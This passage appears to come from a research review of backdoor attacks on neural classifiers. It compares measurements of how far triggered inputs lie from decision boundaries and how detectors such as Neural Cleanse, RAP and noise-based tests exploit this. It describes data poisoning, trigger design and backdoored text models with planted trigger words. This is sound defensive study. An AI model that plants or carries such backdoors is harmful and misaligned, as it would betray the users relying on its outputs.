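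The detector uses universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change the label of most images. Zhang and colleagues start from clean images and build up such a pattern with DeepFool steps until it changes the model's label on 80% of them, or until they reach an iteration limit. They divide the pattern's $\ell_1$ size by its success rate and call the result the attack difficulty. A second network then takes the patterns and their attack difficulty as input and classifies the model as backdoored or not.

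In cross-validation, the detector was 94.4% accurate on handwritten-digit models from a collection of 900, and 92.5% and 92.0% accurate on sets of 200 and 1,000 traffic-sign models, respectively. On the set of 200, it reached 85.0% without using attack difficulty, meaning how hard the models were to fool, and 92.5% with it. Most of its success therefore came from the appearance of the patterns, and attack difficulty added only 7.5 points. The method assumes that the defender has no triggered samples, so it cannot locate any.

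Wang and colleagues measured the shortcut to the target label more directly in *Neural Cleanse*. To find the smallest pattern for each label $k$, they combine a set of colours $\Delta$ with a mask $m$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and turn a clean image $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

The mask determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The search minimizes the classification error for label $k$ plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. It adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of the clean images get label $k$.

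To judge which sizes are abnormal, they compute how far each label's size is from the median size over all labels. They divide this deviation by 1.4826 times the median deviation to get the label's anomaly index. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. A label is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. For example, if five labels need patterns of 50, 52, 55, 60 and 12 pixels, the median is 52 and the deviations are 2, 0, 3, 8 and 40. The median deviation is 3, so the label with 12 pixels has an index of $40/(1.4826 \times 3) \approx 9$.

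Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. Four classified digits, traffic signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, Trojan Attack, whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean models were below 2. In every backdoored model, the true target label needed a smaller pattern than any other label. The test also flagged 23 labels that weren't backdoor targets in a face model with 1,283 labels, and one in another face model, so a label can be unusually easy to reach without being a backdoor's target.

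These results support claim B, but the search looks for one pattern that works on nearly all images, so the size of the pattern depends on the images that are hardest to change. An individual image may need a much smaller change to reach the target region, and perhaps to reach other labels as well.

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on 240 models. For each label $k$, their method starts with an empty pattern and goes through a few hundred clean images. Whenever the model doesn't assign label $k$ to an image with the current pattern, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would produce that label, and adds it to the pattern. A second stage concentrates the pattern on the pixels that matter most. In one CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor to label 0, the final pattern for label 0 had an $\ell_1$ size of 4.49, compared with an average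 of 53.76 for the other nine labels.

The larger comparison also favours claim B. For 50 clean CIFAR-10 models the patterns averaged 48.99, while for two groups of 50 backdoored ones, with triggers of 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 pixels, they averaged 9.83 and 12.02. The tables in *Universal Soldier* cover 175 backdoored models, of which the method detected 171, and 65 clean ones, none of which it flagged. (The paper's conclusion gives the count as 157 out of 160.)

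One row shows why pattern sizes can't safely be treated as distances. For an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, the Neural Cleanse search returned an average size of 0.0 and detected none of the 15 backdoored models. A pattern of size zero cannot change a label, so the search must have failed.

Other experiments move clean images towards whichever boundary an algorithm finds first. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) made adversarial examples without specifying a label. On backdoored models with ten labels, more than 40% of these examples got the target label, regardless of which label was the target, compared with about 11% if they had spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Su and colleagues drew maps of models with seven different backdoors and found that the areas of the clean labels shrink and the target label takes up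 more of the space around them. Edraki and colleagues also found smaller margins around clean data in backdoored models.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that adversarial changes to triggered images tend to restore the original label. This suggests that the source region is often the closest one to a triggered sample, as in the two-pixel example, but it doesn't show how close that region is.

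Abad and colleagues found that clean images can remain close to the target region after a defender has supposedly repaired the model. Some defences reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, yet other small changes to the images still produced the target label more than 90% of the time. A targeted adversarial attack can do this to many ordinary networks too, so Abad and colleagues also examined the hidden-layer values and found that the new changes can move them in the same direction as the original trigger.

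### The smallest shift in the last hidden layer

Neural Cleanse and *Universal Soldier* both search for a pattern and may miss a smaller one. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* by working in the last hidden layer. They can calculate the smallest shift exactly because the scores are linear functions of that layer's values.

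Let $h_i$ be the hidden-layer values of clean image $i$, and let $w_k$ be the weights for label $k$. They look for one vector $s_k$ that moves all the images to label $k$:

$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (h_i + s_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all images } i \text{ and labels } j \ne k.$$

For each competing label $j$, only the image hardest to move matters. With ten labels, this leaves nine conditions regardless of the number of images, and a standard solver finds the optimum.

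They computed the length of $s_k$ for every label and converted each length to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lay above or below the average. The experiment covered six attacks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs with 43 labels, and TinyImageNet with 200. The true target label had the lowest z-score in all 18 backdoored models.

| Dataset | Lowest z-score, clean model | Target label, six backdoored models | Next lowest label, same models |
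|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 |
| Traffic signs | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 |

Iwahana and colleagues attribute the result to backdoor training pulling the target label's boundary towards the clean data, which is claim B. A z-score shows how much a label stands out from the others, but it doesn't measure distance. With ten labels it can't go below −3, and it reaches −3 whenever the other nine labels need equal shifts and the target label needs a smaller one, whether half as large or a tenth. Two of the CIFAR-10 models are already close to that limit, at −2.91 and −2.92. The shifts are also measured in the hidden layer, so their lengths depend on the network's internal scaling.

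### How far the trigger overshoots

Even perfect evidence for claim B wouldn't establish claim A. The trigger-length bound also holds with the clean input's distance to the target region, $d_T(x)$, in place of $d(x)$:

$$d_T(x) + d(x+t) \le \|t\|.$$

For a trigger of a given length, the closer the clean image is to the target region, the deeper inside that region the triggered sample can lie. If the trigger has length 5.2 and the clean image is 5 from the target region, the triggered sample can be at most 0.2 from the boundary. If the clean image is only 0.3 away, the limit rises to 4.9. Strong evidence that clean images lie close to the target region (claim B) therefore weakens the best general argument that triggered samples lie near the boundary (claim A). To connect the two claims, we need to know whether the trigger moves the image farther than it must to reach the target region.

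Wang and colleagues' data can be used to estimate this, because the team compared its smallest patterns with the attackers' triggers. They also identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor, and averaged those neurons' activation over 1,000 images. The last column of the table, calculated from those averages, is the rise in activation caused by the original trigger divided by the rise caused by the smallest pattern.

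| Model | Size of original trigger | Size of smallest pattern found | Ratio of activation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.00 | 1.18 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 1.15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 1.19 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 1.47 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 2.51 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 2.23 |

In the first three models, the smallest pattern is nearly as large as the trigger, and the trigger excites the backdoor neurons only 15% to 20% more than the pattern does. This is the most favourable evidence for claim A in these experiments, since it suggests that the attacker's patch is barely larger or stronger than it needs to be. In the two Trojan Attack models, the trigger is six to eleven times as large as it needs to be and excites those neurons more than twice as much as the pattern does.

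Both comparisons probably understate how far a typical triggered sample is past the boundary. The smallest pattern has to work on more than 99% of clean images, so it already moves most of them further than they need to go to cross the boundary. However, hidden-layer activations don't measure distance in the input, and there may be a shorter way out of the target region than weakening the trigger.

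Iwahana and colleagues' method uses an assumption that, if correct, would make claim A true in the hidden layer. They reason that because attackers keep triggers small, the change a trigger causes in the hidden layer must also be small, and they approximate that change with the smallest shift $s_k$. If the change equaled $s_k$, the triggered versions of the hardest-to-move images would land exactly on the boundary.

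The first step of this argument is doubtful, because a network can amplify a small change to the input into a large one in its hidden layers. The supporting evidence is a strong correlation across neurons between the smallest shift and the trigger's real effect, but a correlation ignores the overall size of the values. If the trigger moved the hidden-layer values five times as far as $s_k$ in the same direction, the correlation would be perfect even though the triggered samples would be far beyond the boundary.

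They also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 models to keep classifying clean images correctly after a shift of $s_k$, which reduced the attacks' average success rate from 99.71% to 2.43%. This could have worked because triggered samples lay close to where $s_k$ puts clean images. But fine-tuning could also have made the network insensitive to that direction, which would block the attacks no matter how far along it the triggered samples were.

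## The case that triggered samples lie far inside the target region

Two studies measured distance to the decision boundary, and both found that triggered samples usually lie farther from it than clean inputs do. In *Burn*, Su and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each image that alters its label. Rajabi and colleagues estimated certified radii by adding random noise. Several other studies found that a trigger makes the model's label unusually stable. Their findings are consistent with these results but don't measure distance.

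### Distances found by search

Su and colleagues backdoored image classifiers with seven many-to-one attacks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 labels) and Tiny ImageNet (200 labels). The poisoning rate was 10%. They ran their version of DeepFool on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images and averaged the $\ell_2$ lengths of the changes it found.

Two of the attacks, Dynamic and SSBA, produce a different trigger for each image, and SSBA's triggers are nearly invisible. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth pattern as its trigger. TrojanNN, the Trojan Attack in Wang and colleagues' experiments, uses a trigger that excites chosen neurons.

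| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.472 |
| BadNets | 1.116 | 0.795 | 2.417 |
| Blended | 1.227 | 0.913 | 3.391 |
| Dynamic | 1.047 | 0.877 | 1.907 |
| Clean-label | 2.151 | 3.693 | 4.809 |
| Low-frequency | 1.312 | 0.690 | 3.131 |
| SSBA | 0.858 | 0.631 | 3.922 |
| TrojanNN | 2.812 | 2.650 | 4.588 |

All 21 average distances for triggered images are above the clean average for the same dataset. The ratio of triggered to clean distance ranges from 1.5, for SSBA on CIFAR-10, to about 14, for the clean-label attack on CIFAR-100. The search can overestimate any of these distances, but the result would reverse only if it overestimated the triggered ones by much more than the clean ones.

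The triggered samples are far from the boundary only compared with clean images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3 by 3 patch can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 5.20, while the BadNets samples were on average 1.116 from the boundary. The trigger-length bound would therefore allow them to lie much farther from it.

The distances for poisoned and clean images also overlap somewhat, which the averages don't show. For CIFAR-100, Su and colleagues computed the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random poisoned image lies farther from the boundary than a random clean one. It was above 0.99 for TrojanNN and the clean-label attack, between 0.90 and 0.94 for four others, and 0.80 for SSBA. So a random clean image lies farther from the boundary than a random SSBA image about a fifth of the time.

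It isn't clear which model the clean average comes from. Each attack produced its own backdoored model, but the table has only one clean figure per dataset. If claim B is right and backdoor training pulls the target region towards clean inputs, the clean distances could differ between attacks.

It is also unclear whether the 1,000 triggered images were training images or new ones. Su and colleagues define "poison samples" as altered training images. For a patch attack this may not matter much, because a poisoned example and a triggered sample look alike. But in a clean-label attack, a poisoned example already belongs to the target class, so its content and its trigger both push the model toward the target label. If the clean-label images in the table were poisoned training images, that would help explain why they have the largest averages on two of the three datasets.

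### The way back to the source label

Su and colleagues also recorded the label each image received when the search ended. On CIFAR-10, between 90% and 96% of the triggered images returned to their correct label, depending on which label that was. If the images had spread evenly over the nine non-target labels, about 11% would have returned to the correct one. They report that clean images did spread evenly over the labels.

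They illustrate this with a picture of a ship that the model classified as an airplane once the trigger was added. They compared the network's internal features for different versions of the picture using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between the features of the clean and triggered pictures was 0.52. After the search changed the triggered picture just enough to alter its label, the model classified it as a ship again, and the similarity with the clean picture rose to 0.88.

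The trigger therefore seems to outweigh the evidence for the source label without erasing it. Suppose the clean picture scores 9 for "ship", 3 for "airplane" and 2 for "bird", and the trigger adds 12 to the airplane score. "Airplane" now has the highest score, 15, but "ship" is second, so the ship region is likely to be the closest other region.

But a sample just outside the ship region would also return to it, so these rates don't add to the evidence on distance.

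The lowest of the rates for the ten labels is 90%, which is odd because one of those labels must be the target of any many-to-one attack. A triggered image that already belongs to the target label cannot return to its correct label, because the search stops only when the label changes. The rate for that label should therefore be close to zero in any single model. Su and colleagues may have pooled models with different targets. They don't name the attack they used for this experiment.

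### Certified radii

Rajabi and colleagues estimated average certified radii for 200 clean and 200 triggered images, using six triggers and five datasets, including German traffic signs, house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of flowers. The BadNets trigger is a white square, the blended trigger is a faint Hello Kitty, and "Nature" is a picture of a coffee mug. The two Trojan triggers are a multicoloured square and a round watermark, and "L2 inv" is a near-invisible pattern that its designers kept small in the $\ell_2$ norm.

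| Dataset | Clean | BadNets | Blended | Nature | Trojan square | Trojan watermark | L2 inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.893 | 0.596 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.648 |
| Traffic signs | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.499 | 0.239 |
| House numbers | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
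| Flowers | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.269 |

The triggered images have a larger radius than the clean images in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average radius is 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with the BadNets square.

The repeated value of 0.893 is almost certainly the largest radius the estimator can return. Nothing in the table exceeds it, and wherever it appears, the standard deviation over the 200 images is 0.001 or less. It is also the same for house numbers and CIFAR-10, although the networks trained on them had different designs.

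Rajabi and colleagues give neither the noise level nor the number of noise draws, so readers cannot confirm the ceiling by calculation. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula at 99.9% confidence, the ceiling would be 0.893 for $\sigma = 0.5$ with about 183 draws, or for $\sigma = 0.25$ with about 39,000. The faster heuristic in this study may have a different ceiling.

If 0.893 is a ceiling, those triggered images may differ from clean ones by more than the table shows, and the table can't be used to rank the strongest triggers.

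The clean radii on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also hard to interpret because they are so small, which may only mean that the noise was too strong for the network. The clean CIFAR-100 average is 0.005, so at most 5% of those images can have had a radius above 0.1. The CIFAR-10 radii suggest that BadNets samples are 58 times as far from the boundary as clean images, whereas Su and colleagues' search puts the ratio at about 2. The radii are good evidence that triggered images keep their labels under noise that changes the labels of clean ones, but poor evidence of how much farther triggered images are from the boundary.

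The choice of clean images could affect the comparison too. Rajabi and colleagues don't say whether they used images of the target label, as in their t-SNE plots, or whether they left out images the model misclassified. This could matter for CIFAR-100 and the flowers, where the clean models were only 56% and 51% accurate. Misclassified images are often ambiguous, so including many of them would lower the clean average.

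The exception is the L2 inv trigger on traffic signs, whose average radius was 0.239, compared with 0.308 for clean images. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. This trigger had the lowest success rate of the six on that dataset, at 90%. Its small length also limits how far past the boundary it can move an image. But the same kind of trigger reached the radius ceiling on house numbers, so a small, nearly invisible trigger doesn't always keep samples near the boundary.

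### Labels that survive noise

*Backdoor Smoothing* found that small amounts of noise rarely changed the labels of triggered samples. This contradicts the hypothesis the paper tested, which is close to claim A. The hypothesis was that if a backdoor is a shortcut between classes, triggered samples might stay close to their original class, and small amounts of noise should often change their labels.

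Their measure, $W_\sigma$, is the entropy of the labels that the model assigns to noisy copies of an input. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input at least 250 times, record the share $p_k$ of copies that receive each label $k$, and compute

$$W_\sigma(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

If all 250 copies get the same label, $W_\sigma$ is 0. If 200 get one label and 50 get another, it is about 0.50. With ten labels, the maximum is about 2.30, which occurs when all the labels are equally common.

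The researchers trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale images of clothing, and larger ones on CIFAR-10. They first compared a batch of clean clothing images with one containing a trigger the network had learned. The labels were far more stable under noise when the trigger was present, especially when the noise was weak. A similar pattern not used in training didn't have this effect, so the stability comes from what the network learned about the trigger, not from pasting a pattern on the image.

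More successful triggers were also more stable. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the average $W_\sigma$ of triggered images and the backdoor's success rate was −0.77. In a many-to-many experiment on Fashion-MNIST, it was −0.58 across 79 pairs of trigger and target label. (A negative correlation means that higher success goes with less variation in the labels.)

Failed attacks may explain part of this correlation. The averages appear to include triggered images on which the backdoor failed. These images remain in the source region, where labels are less stable, so a backdoor that fails more often would have a higher average even if its successful samples were just as stable. Averaging over only the successful samples would remove this effect.

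Rajabi and colleagues' results show that a trigger's success rate isn't enough to predict its stability. The blended trigger succeeded on 99.99% of CIFAR-100 images but had an average radius of only 0.103. This fits the argument in *NCCR* that a small change easily disrupts a faint blended pattern.

A model can also be stable around a pattern that nobody planted. *Backdoor Smoothing* ran the Neural Cleanse search on clean networks and added the patterns it found to images. Its statistical test flagged all of these images as triggered. These patterns are stronger than needed to change the label of most images, and a planted trigger could be too. Universal perturbations, which don't have to send all images to the same label, didn't produce this stability.

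Random noise rarely reaches the nearest boundary, so a low $W_\sigma$ doesn't rule out a boundary close by. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a harsher test, replacing a randomly placed patch of each training image with an adversarial pattern and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. On CIFAR-10 models with BadNets and blended backdoors, most poisoned images changed little, but some clean images were equally stable. Because the patch was placed at random, it also often left the trigger intact, whereas the search in *Burn* was not restricted in this way and could alter the trigger's own pixels.

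### Evidence from text

Boundary distance is harder to define for text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Researchers instead add or replace words and check whether the label or its probability changes.

In one experiment in *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested two backdoored models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf" and the target label was "positive". They inserted the trigger into 20,000 fake reviews of 200 random words each, and the models classified 99.56% and 99.98% of them as positive. When they used ordinary sentences from an encyclopedia dataset instead of random words, the rates were 99.84% and 99.99%, so the trigger determined the label almost regardless of the surrounding text.

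Yang and colleagues then built a detector around a second rare word. They adjusted the numbers the model uses to represent this word until adding it to a clean positive review lowered the probability of "positive" by a set amount, such as 0.1. They expected the word to have much less effect on reviews with a trigger. They tested 15 combinations of dataset and attack, covering reviews and offensive posts, with a threshold that rejected about 1% of clean texts. The detector missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts in 14 combinations and 9.67% in the other.

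The gap between clean and triggered texts is large, but it concerns only one added word, which was adjusted to work against clean texts. A word designed to disrupt the trigger might lower the probability of the target label much more. Removing the trigger "cf" also changes only one word, and it presumably restores the original label.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, made random changes to language models rather than their input texts, and found that triggered texts kept their predicted labels much more often than clean ones. We would expect this if triggered texts lie deep in the target region, because a small shift of the boundary would leave them on the same side. But it would also happen if the boundary moved less near triggered texts than near clean ones.

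A more recent detector, described in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also relies on how texts respond to perturbations. It is designed partly to work without access to the backdoored model. A method that doesn't use that model can't measure distances to its decision boundary, so even a high detection rate would not be evidence against claim A.

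### Why training might have this effect

The usual explanation is that the trigger becomes a dominant feature. Poisoned examples typically come from many source classes, so their contents vary, but they all have the same trigger. The network learns to raise the target class's score whenever the trigger appears, whatever else is in the image. The increase has to be large enough to change the prediction for images that most strongly resemble another class, so it is larger than necessary for the rest.

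For example, suppose the source label's score exceeds the target label's by 4 to 10 points across the poisoned examples. A trigger that always adds the same amount to the target score must add more than 10 points to work on all of them. On an image where the source label led by 6, the target label then leads by more than 4.

Training can keep widening this lead after the network gets the label right, because raising the probability of that label still lowers the loss. The usual loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its training label. This loss falls from 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.001 at 0.999.

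Experiments support parts of this explanation. Yang and colleagues' random-word test shows that a text trigger can work without relying on the surrounding content. Pu and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that a backdoor corresponds to the strongest feature in the training data. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who multiplied all the pixel values in images and found that the labels of poisoned images changed less than those of clean ones.

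The results for Trojan Attack suggest that stronger triggers place samples deeper in the target region. In Wang and colleagues' data, its trigger activated the backdoor neurons more than twice as much as the smallest working pattern did. In Su and colleagues' measurements, the attack has the largest or second-largest average distance on every dataset. Rajabi and colleagues' two Trojan triggers reach the maximum measurable value on CIFAR-10 and the flower dataset, although the watermark's average on traffic signs is only 0.499. These attacks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trigger strength.

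Rajabi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the link between trigger and target. They weakened the link by retraining CIFAR-10 models with correct labels on a random half of the triggered training images. If a strong link places triggered samples far from the boundary, this change should move them closer to it, and a detector that looks for large distances should get worse. With the BadNets square, the detector's score fell from 0.77 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.91 to 0.69 for L2 inv and to 0.80 for the blended trigger. It changed by 0.04 or less for the other three triggers, which continued to stand out.

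None of these studies tested whether a large lead in score produces a large distance from the decision boundary. A network that responds strongly to a small trigger may also respond strongly to small damage to that trigger, so even a large lead could disappear after a small change. Su and colleagues propose that triggered samples occupy a separate "backdoor subspace" where the model is highly confident, and that leaving it therefore takes a larger change. They measured the distances but did not test this explanation.

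Attacks that give each image its own trigger are harder to explain this way. The poisoned examples in Dynamic and SSBA share no single pattern, but their triggered samples are still farther from the boundary than clean images on all three datasets. The network may recognize something that the different triggers have in common. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to varying triggers if we treat each one as a draw from a common distribution, but they leave the defence against such attacks to future work.

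### What the theory can establish

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some perturbation lowers the target probability more for every clean target-label input than for any triggered one. One condition is that the trigger works on every input outside the target region, not just on natural ones.

Suppose this condition holds for a trigger that adds a fixed change $t$, and let $d_T(x)$ be the distance from a clean input $x$ to the target region. Every point within that distance of $x$ is outside the target region, so adding $t$ must move all of these points into it. Together they form a ball of the same size around $x+t$, and therefore

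$$d(x+t) \ge d_T(x) \ge d(x).$$

The triggered sample is then at least as far from the boundary as its clean version, which contradicts claim A. The two-pixel classifier shows why the condition matters. Adding 4 to the second pixel works on every point within 1.79 of the clean point $(-1, 0)$, and the triggered sample is 1.79 from the boundary. Adding only 2.1 works on the clean point but fails on its neighbour $(-1, -0.5)$, and the triggered sample is only 0.09 from the boundary.

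The random-word experiment supports the condition, but it doesn't include inputs chosen to make the trigger fail. The argument also doesn't fully apply to patches, because a patch overwrites the pixels beneath it. The condition therefore protects a triggered image against changes elsewhere but not against changes to the patch.

Pu and colleagues offer a different argument, based on a simplified model of a neural network called kernel regression. In this model, every training example $z_i$ votes on a new input $x$, and nearby examples have more weight:

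$$\phi_t(x) = \frac{\sum_i Q(x, z_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i Q(x, z_i)}, \qquad Q(x,z) = e^{-2\gamma\|x-z\|^2}.$$

Here $\phi_t(x)$ is the probability of the target label, $y_i$ is 1 if $z_i$ has the target label in training and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Outside the patch, a clean training image and its poisoned copy are equally far from a triggered image. Under the patch, only the poisoned copy matches the triggered image, so its label has more weight in the model's prediction. If there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the poisoned examples outweigh the clean ones and the model outputs the target label. Changing the triggered image outside the patch affects both weights equally, so it cannot change the output.

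The theorem in *Mellivora Capensis* goes further and puts no limit on the perturbation. This cannot be right, because one possible perturbation removes the trigger and restores the clean image. The last step of the proof omits the perturbation's effect on the pixels under the patch, where an attack on the trigger would do the most damage.

We can use the same model to estimate how much damage the trigger can take. Suppose all clean images look the same under the patch, and the patch changes them by a length $L$. Let $r$ be the number of poisoned examples per clean one, and ignore clean images that already have the target label. If we move the patch's pixels back towards their original values, the votes tie after a fraction

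$$s = \frac12 - \frac{\ln(1/r)}{4\gamma L^2}$$

of the way. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, $s$ is one half, so the triggered sample is no farther from the boundary than the clean image is from the target region. With 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and $\gamma L^2 = 3$, $s$ is about one quarter. The triggered sample is then closer to the boundary than the clean image is to the target region.

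In this simplified model, triggered samples move towards the boundary as the attacker uses fewer poisoned examples. Pu and colleagues found stable labels at a poisoning rate of 5%, far below the 50% at which their theorem applies, so real networks may learn the trigger more strongly than the simplified model predicts. The distances in *Burn* all come from models with a 10% poisoning rate, so we can't tell from them whether the rate matters.

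## Why the measurements disagree

Most of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in how the researchers changed the images, which triggers they used and which clean images they chose for comparison. Rotating an image damages a trigger far more than weak noise does, and a visible patch is harder to undo than a faint pattern. These differences don't explain why two studies found very different distances from the boundary for images with the same kinds of faint trigger.

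### Noise and damage to the trigger

Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), found that poisoned images react more strongly than clean ones when someone transforms them. This looks like the opposite of the stability that other researchers found under noise. Their measure is

$$\Delta(x) = \|h(x) - h(\tau(x))\|_2^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of hidden-layer values for an image and $\tau(x)$ is the same image after a rotation and an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch or slant it.

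Chen, Wu and Wang trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet, using eight attacks and a poisoning rate of 10%, and then transformed the training images. In their plots of CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets and blended triggers, $\Delta$ tends to be much larger for poisoned images than for clean ones. A t-SNE plot shows the poisoned images in a cluster of their own before the transformation and among clean images of their source classes afterwards. They think the network overfits to the trigger because the trigger varies much less than the objects in the pictures.

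A triggered sample can keep the backdoor's target label under noise but lose it when someone blurs, moves or covers the trigger. The table illustrates this with a white 3 by 3 patch on a black CIFAR-10 image. It gives the $\ell_2$ length of each change, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the length of the part of the change that falls on the patch.

| Change | Total length | Length on the patch |
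|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 2.77 | 0.26 |
| Blur (average over 3 by 3 pixels) | 2.78 | 2.24 |
| Shift by one pixel | 4.24 | 3.00 |
| Cover the patch in black | 5.20 | 5.20 |

The noise and the blur change the image by almost the same amount, but the noise spreads over the whole image and the blur falls mostly on the trigger. Even the one-pixel shift makes a change nearly four times as large as the average distance to the boundary that Su and colleagues found for BadNets samples, which was 1.116. A triggered sample can therefore lose the target label after a small rotation without being especially close to the boundary.

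A large $\Delta$ isn't evidence of a nearby boundary either. If a poisoned image starts deep inside the target region and ends up in its source region, its hidden-layer values have to change a lot. The values of a clean image that keeps its label may hardly change, even if the image started close to a boundary.

The results also depend on the strength of the noise. *NCCR* describes an experiment on one network with a 5 by 5 white square as the trigger. The researchers took 1,000 test images, made a triggered copy of each, and measured how much random noise changed the outputs of the network's neurons. On a scale from 0 to 255, noise of size 8 changed the outputs less for the triggered images, although both changes were tiny. Noise of size 256 changed them more for the triggered images, although both versions were unrecognizable by then. This is probably because weak noise leaves the square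 intact, while strong noise destroys it and switches off the neurons that respond to it.

This experiment measures neuron outputs, not boundary distance, and it covers only one trigger. The paper also contradicts itself, since its introduction describes triggered inputs in general as much less robust than clean ones. The paper's claim that images with faint blended triggers are less robust than clean images may still be right, but the experiment with weak and strong noise doesn't include any.

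### Patches and whole-image triggers

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested faint triggers alongside visible ones. They trained a network on each poisoned dataset, then searched for a small change to each training image that would raise the network's error. The search used five steps of the iterative fast gradient sign method and could change each colour value by at most 2/255 (1/255 for Tiny ImageNet). They then divided the images into two groups by whether the error stayed low or became high.

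The backdoors fall into two categories based on how their poisoned images respond to the search. Images poisoned with BadNets, the Trojan trigger, the clean-label attack or IAB, which uses a different stripe pattern for each image, mostly resist it. Blend, SSBA and WaNet alter the whole image, and on CIFAR-10 their poisoned images are about as susceptible to the search as clean ones. The table shows the percentages of poisoned images and of clean images that ended up in the high-error group, calculated from the group's size and the share of it that was poisoned.

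| Trigger | CIFAR-10: poisoned / clean | Traffic signs: poisoned / clean | Tiny ImageNet: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 / 91 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 77 |
| Trojan | 0 / 85 | 0 / 53 | 0 / 78 |
| IAB | 3 / 92 | 0 / 52 | 1 / 81 |
| Blend | 90 / 90 | 49 / 76 | 17 / 78 |
| SSBA | 94 / 90 | 23 / 95 | 62 / 74 |
| WaNet | 99 / 85 | 99 / 59 | 50 / 79 |

The result for visible triggers is the same on all three datasets and agrees with the large distances in *Burn*. None of the clean-label attack's poisoned CIFAR-10 images fell in the high-error group either.

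For whole-image triggers, the result depends on the dataset. On traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, poisoned images were more robust than clean ones in five of the six comparisons. The exception, WaNet on traffic signs, is the best evidence for claim A in these experiments, because the predicted label changed for nearly all the poisoned images but only 59% of the clean ones. But WaNet also adds correctly labeled distorted images to the training data, twice as many as the poisoned ones, and these count as clean here.

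The small differences on CIFAR-10 may not mean much. The high-error group contained exactly 90.00% of the images for Blend, for SSBA and for an unpoisoned dataset, which suggests that the procedure caps the group at that share.

The limit on each colour value also makes patches harder to undo than whole-image patterns. A patch can change a value by its full range of 1, so a change of 2/255 undoes less than 1% of it. Zhao and Wressnegger blended in their whole-image pattern at an opacity of 0.1, so it changes each value by at most 0.1, and a change of 2/255 can undo at least about 8% of that. A search under the $\ell_2$ norm has no limit on each value and can concentrate its whole change on the patch. BadNets samples can therefore completely resist the search limited to 2/255 per value and still be only about 1 from the boundary in the $\ell_2$ norm.

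The choice of norm doesn't explain why the results for faint triggers on CIFAR-10 disagree. Changing every value in an image by at most 2/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.43. If a high error means a wrong label, about nine in ten of Zhao and Wressnegger's Blend and SSBA images must therefore lie within 0.43 of a boundary. Su and colleagues found average distances of 1.227 and 0.858 for the same two attacks. If both studies scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, these results are hard to reconcile for similar networks and triggers.

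The gap could come partly from Su and colleagues' search, which is greedy and may have missed shorter changes around these samples. The triggers may also have differed in strength, and the networks may have trained for different lengths of time. Running both searches on the same backdoored network would show how much of the gap comes from the search.

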